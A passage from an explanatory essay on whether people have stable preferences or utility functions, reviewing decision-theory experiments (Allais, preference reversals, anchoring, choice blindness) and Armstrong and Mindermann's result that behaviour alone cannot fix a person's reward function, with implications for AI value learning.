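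Maurice can defend himself by seeing what the agent is doing and turning down the first swap. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore constructs more elaborate pumps meant to work even on people who plan ahead. But these arguments concern what a rational person would prefer, and we also want to know whether real people's preferences go in circles.

Tversky tested whether people's preferences are transitive in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His five gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1 in 24 to the chance of winning and taking 25 cents off the prize. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, ignoring the small difference in probability, but chose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. However,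 Tversky had picked his eight subjects from a larger group because they seemed prone to such cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that most such data are also consistent with preferences that are transitive at any one time but vary from one occasion to the next. The evidence against transitivity is much weaker than the evidence against independence.

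### Options a person cannot rank

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann said that all the axioms of utility theory describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness was the only one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

Suppose Nadia is offered a job by the sea at her present salary. She would be able to swim every day, but she would lose her colleagues. She can't say which job she prefers. Her boss then offers her another £500 a year to stay. She certainly prefers her present job with the £500 to the same job without it, so if she had been indifferent between the two jobs, the extra money would have made her prefer to stay. But she still can't say which she prefers. She therefore neither prefers one of the original options nor is indifferent between them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. Their own example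 is a harder choice, between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

Aumann showed that without completeness there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever Nadia prefers, but a higher number no longer implies that she prefers it. We could give her present job a 6, the same job with the £500 a 6.1, and the job by the sea either a 7 or a 5. Both versions fit every preference she has, but treating either one as her utility function would credit her with a preference she lacks. We could avoid this by keeping all the functions that fit and saying that she prefers one job to another only when all of them give the first a higher number.

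If the philosopher Joseph Raz is right, Nadia may have no ranking to discover. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that two goods can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. He thought that in such cases there is no further truth about which is better. Ruth Chang agreed in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that goods can fail to be better, worse or equal, but she thought they could still be related in a fourth way, which she called being "on a par". In one of her cases, a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea still isn't better than the coffee.

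Raz and Chang were writing about goodness, and Aumann about preferences, and a person's preferences can fail to match how good the options are. Nadia might firmly prefer the sea although the jobs are incommensurable, or she might have no preference between two jobs when one is plainly better, because she has never thought about them. Incommensurable goods make gaps in her preferences reasonable, but they don't prove that the gaps exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

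Gustafsson also has a money pump for incomplete preferences. Nadia starts with her present job plus the £500. She is willing to swap this for the job by the sea, and then to swap that for her present job without the £500, which leaves her with something she likes less than what she had at the start. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied in 2023 that she can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she would keep the job by the sea after the first swap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this convincing and conclude that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

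Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that someone with gaps in their preferences would still have reason to fill them in. Suppose Nadia's salary in town has a 90 percent chance of being good and a 10 percent chance of being poor. She prefers the good salary to the poor one but can't rank either against the sea. If she waits to learn the salary and then tosses a coin, she has a 45 percent chance of the good salary, a 5 percent chance of the poor one, and a 50 percent chance of the sea. She could instead plan to choose the sea whenever the salary is poor, and four times in nine when it is good. That gives her a 50 percent chance of the good salary and a 50 percent chance of the sea, with no risk of the poor salary. The plan is clearly better, but it commits her to choosing the sea over the poorly paid job every time, just as if she preferred it.

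The argument requires Nadia to assign probabilities to her own future choices, and a defender of gaps can reject that requirement. Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, they have only given her a reason to acquire a preference she doesn't yet have.

### Two claims to keep apart

Critics of utility theory often conflate the claim that people violate its axioms with the claim that even someone who satisfied them all would have a utility function only as a summary of her preferences.

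The experiments support the first claim strongly for independence, fairly well for completeness, and only weakly for transitivity. They don't bear on the second. If one person kept every axiom by adding up a quantity in her head and another made the same choices from a memorised table, we couldn't tell from their choices which was which. The theorem itself supports the second claim, because it yields only a summary of a person's choices. It leaves open whether some people also have such a quantity in their heads.

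The claims need to be kept separate because the usual replies to Allais address only the first. If one of those replies succeeded completely, Nadia would have a utility function in the sense that a country has an average rainfall. It would be a fact about her that someone could learn, but it would not be a hidden cause of what she does.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Broome doesn't think Maurice is irrational. Staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the Alps are different outcomes, because only the second is cowardly. Once we count them separately, Maurice's preferences don't form a circle. He prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to the Alps, and the Alps to staying at home like a coward.

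The same treatment works for Allais. Someone who takes A and draws ticket 34 gets nothing when she could have had 2,400 pounds for certain, and she will regret her choice. Someone who gets nothing with C gave up only a 34 percent chance of that money, so she has much less to regret. Suppose 2,400 pounds has a utility of 1 and 2,500 pounds has a utility of 1.04, while getting nothing has a utility of −0.5 under A, where she regrets it, and 0 under C or D. Then A has an expected utility of 0.9982, just below 1 for B, and C has 0.3432, just above 0.34 for D. A utility function can therefore fit the common pattern of choosing B over A and C over D.

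This can be done for any choices. If Maurice paid the travel agent all day, we could say that he valued each swap for its own sake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may have a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Even something that never acts maximises a utility function of this kind. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, we learn nothing about a person by finding one that fits her choices.

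Broome proposed that we count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home, since cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about, but he may not distinguish a swap on Tuesday from the same swap on Wednesday. This rule keeps the theory from being empty, but now we have to decide what it is reasonable for Maurice to care about before we can say whether he has a utility function. If we think regret over a lottery ticket is unreasonable, we have to conclude that most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects have no utility function. Broome's version therefore can't describe what people value without judging it, as the theory was supposed to do.

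There is also a technical problem. The theorem requires a person to rank every gamble that we can build from the outcomes, including those that give a single outcome for certain. But nobody can be certain of getting "nothing, after passing up a sure 2,400" unless 2,400 was on offer and the gamble was bound to lose. We can state a preference about such a case, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal it.

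### Treating departures as mistakes

The statistician Leonard Savage reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that his first answers to Allais's two problems violated his own axioms. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000, and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. He then rewrote the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each problem, his choice made no difference to the prize on 89 of the tickets, and the other 11 tickets offered the same choice in both problems. He still preferred the $500,000 on those 11, so he changed his answer to the second problem and said that he had corrected an error.

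Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car and makes the common mistake of wanting to add a radio because its price looks small next to the car's. The man then realises that he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

Like Savage, many people see their Allais choices as mistakes, though far from all do. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against independence, and the students kept violating it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, then showed them where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms.

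Even for those who agree with him, the axioms rule out choosing both B and C without determining which choice to give up. If u(0) is 0 and u(2,400) is 1, someone who keeps B and switches to D values 2,500 at less than about 1.03, while someone who keeps C and switches to A values it at more. Savage relied on the choice on eleven tickets because he found it the clearest. Another person might think it obvious that 33 chances at the bigger prize beat 34 at the smaller one, and correct herself the other way. She has learned something about her utility function only if her preferences already determined which correction was right; otherwise, she has made up a utility function.

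AI researchers usually treat mistakes as random. In their standard model, which they call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice c follows

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c).

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The model is useful, but it can't explain the choices people make in the Allais problem. With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on β and the difference in expected utility. The algebra above shows that B's expected utility exceeds A's by 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500) − 0.01u(0), and D's exceeds C's by the same amount. If β doesn't change between the questions, each person should be as likely to choose B as D, and any group should choose them about equally often. In the experiment, 82 percent chose B and 17 percent chose D.

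Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating mistakes as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly, an approach called resource rationality. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. Resource rationality could explain why Savage answered as he did at first, but it explains less well why Slovic and Tversky's students kept their answers after reading the argument against them.

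### A maximiser inside the brain

*A case for AI alignment being difficult* assumes that a good model of the brain would include at least one part that roughly maximises expected utility, and takes human values to be what such parts pursue. The post acknowledges that this assumption is somewhat problematic and leaves the details to neuroscience. It makes the assumption because talk of aligning a machine with human values makes no sense without at least a preliminary definition of them.

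The proposal is more resilient than it looks, because parts that each satisfy the axioms can together make up a person who violates them. Suppose three maximisers in Maurice's brain decide by majority vote. One wants to get away and ranks Rome first, the Alps second and home last. Another wants comfort and ranks home first, then Rome, then the Alps. The third wants excitement and hates museums, so it ranks the Alps first, then home, then Rome. Rome beats the Alps by two votes to one, home beats Rome by two to one, and the Alps beat home by two to one. Maurice's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each maximiser's ranking is consistent.

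So the experiments on people's choices can neither refute nor support the proposal, for the same reason, and it needs evidence from the brain. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded neurons in monkeys while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some cells fired in proportion to how much an offer was worth to the monkey, whichever juice it was. This looks like a common scale in the brain for valuing juices, but it falls far short of showing that some part of Nadia ranks lungs, colleagues and swimming consistently across every gamble.

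Even if neuroscientists found several maximisers in Nadia, we would still have to ask which of them represented her values. The post leaves open whether there is one utility function or many and says the difference doesn't matter for its purposes, but the whole argument between Nadia's sister and friend depends on it.

### Doing without a single scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws the broadest conclusion from all this. It rejects every part of what it calls the "preferentist" approach, a set of views on which people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents must do so, and a well-behaved AI system should satisfy people's preferences, adding them up when there are many people. One of its objections applies even to people who satisfy every axiom. Utility theory covers how to pursue what we prefer but not whether it deserves pursuing, so the man who loves torturing animals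 could meet all four axioms.

Instead of a single scale, the paper proposes modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Nadia would first judge the two jobs separately for company, for swimming and for money. She would then weigh those judgements against one another where she could, leave a gap where she couldn't, and act on the resulting ranking. This describes her hesitation far better than the numbers 6 and 7 did, and it keeps a record of why she chose. The paper still allows for utility functions, because a list of every comparison Nadia would make would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation, and because people are often willing to trade their values off against one another within a narrow task.

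However, the model doesn't specify what to put in the first stage. Nadia's sister would include a judgement about health, and her friend would include one about what other people expect. Both could then go through the remaining stages and reach everything Nadia reaches.

Later writers have mostly built on the paper. A research brief by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) in Munich repeats its claim that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* starts from the paper and tries to measure how common the approach is. Of the 94 papers it examines, 79 percent did not define values, 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for them, and 87 percent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

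Those figures need some care. The sample was drawn from work citing four well-known papers, most of them about training AI systems on human ratings. That kind of training fits a reward function to the ratings, so, as the paper says, utility maximisation was likely to turn up often. The readers who assessed the sample also had trouble applying some of the questions. Pairs of readers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but after a correction for agreement by chance they scored only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

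The study also claims that anyone who adopts this framework must believe, at a minimum, that values are individual, rational, static and the output of a utility function. Some researchers may believe that, but using the mathematics doesn't commit them to it. An engineer, like an economist, can fit a utility function to Nadia's ratings because it summarises them conveniently, and have no opinion about what is in her head.

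## Whether preferences are read off or formed when people are asked

The economist in the previous section worked out Nadia's numbers from her choices. He could also have asked how much cash she would accept in place of each outcome, and ranked the outcomes by price. Utility theory assumes that both methods give the same ranking, an assumption psychologists call *procedure invariance*. Weighing works this way. The same parcel turns out heavier whether we put two parcels on either side of a balance or weigh each one on a kitchen scale.

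If Nadia consults a ranking stored in her head whenever someone asks, the two methods should agree for her as well. Any mistakes she makes should go one way about as often as the other. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues instead, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), that when people face important, complex or unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment, they build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". A 2006 book of the same title, edited by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that people build them from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. If so, anyone who knows what a question draws attention to should be able to predict which way the answers will lean.

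Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to describe different views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view, that people form preferences when they are asked. But the pitch still limits the call, since no umpire could call a strike on a ball that went over the batter's head. Similarly, what people already care about may limit which preferences they can form.

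### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed in the 1960s that people seemed to choose between bets mostly by the chance of winning, but to price them mostly by the amount they could win. This suggested that people might choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair, and later priced each bet separately.

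They ran three experiments. The last two columns of the table give, for each kind of choice, the share that people later contradicted with their prices.

| People | Price asked for | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling, real play | 56% | 11% |

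Carelessness would have produced about as many contradictions in one direction as in the other. People also weren't indifferent between the bets. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. The average was 2.94, and ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents below.

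Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three. He had asked for 400 points each time to give up the safe bet, but 500 to 650 to give up the long shot. He said "Yeah" when Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

Two years later they ran the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic recounts that in one typical pair of bets, 87 percent of the people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

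The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen reasons the reversals might not matter to economics. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. Grether and Plott paid some subjects according to their answers, let subjects say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the questions. In their first experiment, with about ninety students, those who chose the safe bet reversed 56 percent of the time when their pay didn't depend on their answers and 70 percent of the time when it did.

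A person who reverses might have preferences that run in a circle, like Maurice's, or she might give different answers to different kinds of question. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) describes a test that distinguishes the two. Suppose she chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7. We then ask her to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet, her preferences form a circle. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot relative to her own choices. Slovic reports that a tenth of the reversals were circles. The rest came from the difference between pricing and choosing, and most of those from people overpricing the long shot.

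People may give the prize so much weight when they set a price because both are in dollars. When the prizes were things like a week's pass to the cinema, preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Reversals also occur without risk. When people were offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later one.

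The effect also occurs outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives but cost much more per life saved. Others saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives, so a government that wanted to follow its citizens' preferences on road safety would first have to decide how to ask about them.

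Economists eventually found conditions in which preference reversals faded. Slovic credits two teams with eradicating them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for contradicting themselves. Collins and James (2015) write more cautiously that one of those teams, Cox and Grether, reduced them. The markets may have taught people to report a stored ranking accurately. But people with no stored ranking could also have learned to be consistent, just by remembering their earlier answers and sticking to them.

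### Prices from a random number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) turns the suspicion that people form preferences when asked into a theory. In one experiment, 55 MBA students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Each student had a chance of actually buying one product based on these answers. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

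Yet more than 95 percent of the class valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer starts with only a rough range, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If the first price she hears falls inside the range, she answers one way or the other. She then remembers that answer and keeps her other prices consistent with it, so they look as though they came from stable preferences.

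People might be bad at guessing how much they will enjoy a keyboard, so a further experiment used something they could try first. In it, 132 people listened to a piercing 30-second noise through headphones. Some then considered being paid 10 cents to hear it again, and others 50 cents. When they later said how much they would have to be paid to hear more of it, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and the difference persisted as they gained experience with the noise.

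Later attempts to repeat the shopping result have been much less successful. The blog post *Replicating anchoring effects* reports that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis re-examined the effect for common market goods and found "very weak anchoring effects". *Not all anchors are created equal* (2013) tested several kinds of starting number on familiar products and found an effect only when people saw the number as a plausible price. This makes the shopper's behaviour easier to understand. If she had no idea what a trackball costs, she could sensibly treat a plausible price as information about the cost, without inventing a preference.

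Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest review of the subject, combines 2,601 results and finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who has seen a high number gives a higher answer than about four in five of those who have seen a low one. But the review covers many kinds of judgement, and it finds smaller effects, or none, when the number is random or people have a financial incentive to answer carefully. In the MBA class, the number was more or less random and a real purchase was at stake. So the $56 keyboard is weak evidence that people make up what they would pay, and the reversals are much stronger evidence that preferences are constructed.

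### Defending a choice one did not make

Anchors and bets change which answer people give. The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues changed the answers afterwards, to see whether people would notice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at once in only 13 percent of these cases, or about a quarter including suspicions they mentioned later. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had turned down, such as liking her earrings when the woman they had picked wore none.

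Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a clipboard, one of which said that governments ought to forbid (or, in its reversed form, permit) large-scale surveillance of email. When someone turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard peeled off two of the statements and exposed their opposites underneath, so the person's ratings now applied to the reverse of what they had rated. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the altered statements, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

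Hall and colleagues did something similar with 162 voters shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, altering their answers to place them on the opposite political side. The voters noticed no more than 22 percent of the alterations.

Politeness or trust in one's own handwriting may explain some of this. A woman who reads that she once agreed with something may assume she had a good reason and try to reconstruct it. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people look up a stored opinion whenever they explain themselves, but they don't establish that she had no opinion when she first answered. In later work by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), people who had defended an altered answer still leaned toward it a week later. Nadia, too, may be forming her explanation of why she smokes as she gives it.

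### A seminary student in a hurry

Other experiments look at people's behavior rather than their answers, and test whether values have much to do with it. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others on jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who believed they had plenty of time, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those who believed they were just on time and 10 percent of those who believed they were late.

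Those percentages come from small groups, in which 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students helped. If two more of the late students had helped, their rate would have been 30 percent, so the study is decent evidence that hurry matters but a poor guide to how much. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 10 of 19 helped, compared with 6 of the 21 others. Darley and Batson could not distinguish that difference from chance, but with 40 students they couldn't rule out a sizeable effect either.

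It is also unclear what the result shows about the students' values. Darley and Batson noted that a late student had someone depending on him to turn up, and that some of those who hurried past arrived looking anxious. They may have cared about the man in the doorway and gone on anyway. Even a person with stable values would behave differently in different circumstances, just as someone who lends a friend £10 may refuse to lend him £1,000.

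People who argue that situations overpower values usually cite the Stanford Prison Experiment alongside this study. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because several guards had become cruel. There was no comparison group, and the volunteers had answered an advertisement for a study of prison life, which may have attracted unusual people. Worse, Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) used the archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards what results they hoped for and coached them in how to produce them. One member of the team pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo disputed the criticisms, but guards who follow instructions in what they believe is a worthwhile study tell us little about how a situation alone affects people's behavior.

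### What people say they value over years

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studies values, which are much broader than the price someone puts on a keyboard. He defines them as general goals that people apply across many situations and use as guiding principles in life. His 1992 theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together and opposite ones, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

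In one of his questionnaires, Schwartz describes a series of people, including someone who thinks it important to be rich, and asks, "How much like you is this person?" Some people say "like me" to nearly everything, so he subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. This leaves how much priority they give each value relative to the others. As with the wines, he relies on the order more than on the absolute level.

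Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that people in dozens of countries rank values in a similar order on average, with benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom. But a group's average can stay the same while its members' priorities change relative to each other, so researchers also question the same people again and correlate the two sets of answers. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) did this with thousands of New Zealanders over three years, and Vecchione and colleagues (2016) with young Italians over eight. In both studies, people who gave a value more weight than other participants at the start mostly still did at the end, although the correlations were well short of perfect.

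Some of the movement looks like real change rather than noise. Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that the changes followed Schwartz's circle. When one value rose in importance, its neighbours tended to rise and the values opposite to fall. Random answers would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Stated values predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express those values, as reported by themselves and by people who knew them. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation but only slight for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. Social pressure may explain the difference, since it leads nearly everyone to be kind to colleagues some of the time, whether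 or not they value kindness, but leads few people to take up parachuting.

People can also give a steady answer without having thought much about it. Maio and Olson argued in *Values as Truisms* (1998) that people hold many of their values without having considered why, much as they believe that brushing one's teeth is good. When the researchers asked participants to write down their reasons for particular values, the participants' ratings shifted. Someone could say in a survey every year that equality matters a great deal to her, yet become less sure the first time anyone asks her why.

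### Noise, distortion and the missing fact

Political scientists have argued since Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) about whether unstable answers are poor measurements of something stable or whether there is nothing there to measure. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people changed sides so often that Converse thought most of them had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Their party loyalties hardly changed over the same period.

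Christopher Achen (1975) blamed the questions for much of the change in people's answers. Suppose half of the variation in answers comes from people's opinions and half from vague wording, mood and guesswork. Then the answers from two interviews will correlate at only 0.5, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Once Achen allowed for such errors, the opinions looked far steadier. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder supported him in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). When they averaged answers to many questions on the same broad topic, people's views looked much more stable than their answers to any one question.

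The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, in *The Person and the Situation* (1991), put the correlation between a person's traits and what she does in a single new situation at 0.3 at most, which sounds damning. But suppose that people's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at just 0.2. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two averages of k occasions each is

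kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between single occasions. With 25 occasions in each average, that comes to 0.86. Watching Nadia pass or enter the shop on one evening would tell us little, but we could learn a lot about her from fifty evenings.

However, averaging removes errors only if they go in different directions, and the errors in the betting experiments don't. If the student who said "Yeah" had priced his two bets a thousand times, we would know his average prices very precisely, but they might still contradict his choices. To conclude that measurement had distorted one, we would need a reason to trust the other. Slovic points out that calling the long shot "overpriced" doesn't imply that choices reveal the true preference. Physics explains why the hand is wrong about the cold iron railing and the thermometer is right, but nobody has a comparable theory of why people's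 choices should be right and their prices wrong.

The idea that measurement disturbs an existing preference explains some of these results but not others. It fits Converse's voters, whose answers become more stable when researchers ask more and better questions. The student may have no exact price for either procedure to measure, though he surely preferred either bet to losing 100 points. Ariely's idea of a range fits him well. His preferences may rule out many answers without picking one, as the flight of the ball rules out some of the umpire's calls.

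Some of what Nadia's sister says about her is therefore much more likely to be right than the rest. Nadia's concern for her health is a broad priority, and these tend to last for years and show up however people are asked. Whether she values her health more than ten minutes on the office steps is a close comparison between unlike things, and she might answer differently if her sister asked her to choose than if a colleague asked what she would pay to keep the breaks. If the sister's "really" covers that comparison too, she may be claiming to know a preference that Nadia hadn't formed before anyone asked.

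## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

What Nadia does depends on her beliefs and mistakes as well as her values. So her sister couldn't settle the argument just by watching her instead of asking her questions, even if she followed Nadia for a year and wrote down every packet she bought, every packet she threw away, and every time she took the long way home. If Nadia buys cigarettes on a Friday evening, the same purchase could have any of three explanations. She may simply value smoking. She may want to stop but believe, wrongly, that one last packet will make it easier. Or she may want to stop, know that the packet won't help, and give in.

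A longer record would not settle which explanation is right, because we can always adjust what we say about Nadia's beliefs or mistakes until every explanation makes the same prediction about Saturday.

### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this problem an exact form. They describe a person using three things:

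- Her policy, π, lists what she does in every situation she could meet.
- Her reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation.
- Her planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill at getting what she wants, and all her biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. An observer who wants to know what Nadia values has to infer R from π without knowing p.

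To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she already knows Nadia's whole policy. She can predict everything Nadia would do, even in situations that never arise, so more watching can't teach her anything. Asking Nadia what she values can't settle the matter either, because her answer is another action the observer can already predict.

Suppose Nadia faces only three situations. In the morning, with half a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen, she throws it away. On a good evening she walks past the open shop, and on a bad evening she goes in and buys more. The following three pairs fit this policy perfectly.

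| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 1 for what Nadia does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Contrarian | −1 for what Nadia does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Sleepwalker | 0 for everything | Follows Nadia's list whatever the rewards are |

The contented smoker likes smoking on bad evenings and getting rid of her cigarettes in the morning, and she always does what she likes. The contrarian has the opposite tastes and always acts against them, while the sleepwalker doesn't want anything.

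Beyond these examples, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every possible policy. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that returns Nadia's list whatever reward function we give it. We could say, for example, that Nadia cares only about the number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square and is very bad at acting on that. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after a family of results showing that no learning method beats the others without assumptions about the problem.

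*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Someone who wants to help Nadia can't treat two theories of her values that way, even if they predict the same behaviour. If she is the contented smoker, a kind friend might buy her cigarettes on bad evenings, but if she is the contrarian, he should hide them.

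We can calculate how badly the helper might do. Suppose the possible plans for Nadia's week score from 0 to 10 under some reward function, and no reward function gives a wider range. A plan that scores 7 falls 3 short of the best one under that function and 7 short under the opposite one. The two losses always add up to 10, so any plan the helper chooses will fall at least 5 short under one of the two functions, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It describes only the worst case, and few people would give both reward functions equal weight, but we can't use Nadia's behaviour to justify unequal weights.

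### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that Nadia is a contrarian sounds needlessly complicated, so we might expect this preference to rule it out.

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function does not rule out the sleepwalker, the contented smoker or the contrarian. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Nadia's real policy, which covers thousands of situations, is a million characters long. Any pair that fits the policy also gives us the policy once we feed the reward function to the planner, which might take another hundred characters. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than a million characters, or we would have a shorter program for the policy. But we can build the sleepwalker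 by adding a line to the policy that says "ignore the rewards and do this", and the contented smoker and the contrarian also take only a few lines. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.

By the same argument, we can't use simplicity to determine even whether Nadia likes a thing or hates it. If we take any sensible account of her, reverse every reward, and reverse the planner so that it aims for what it previously avoided, the new account fits her behaviour equally well and differs by only two minus signs. Which account needs the minus signs depends on the programming language, so even a strict preference for the simpler account doesn't settle the question.

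The choice of language is a weakness in the argument. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Nadia and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs can do basic things, such as reverse a sign or find the largest number in a list. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the requirement seems fair, since anyone designing the special language would already have to know which account of Nadia is sensible.

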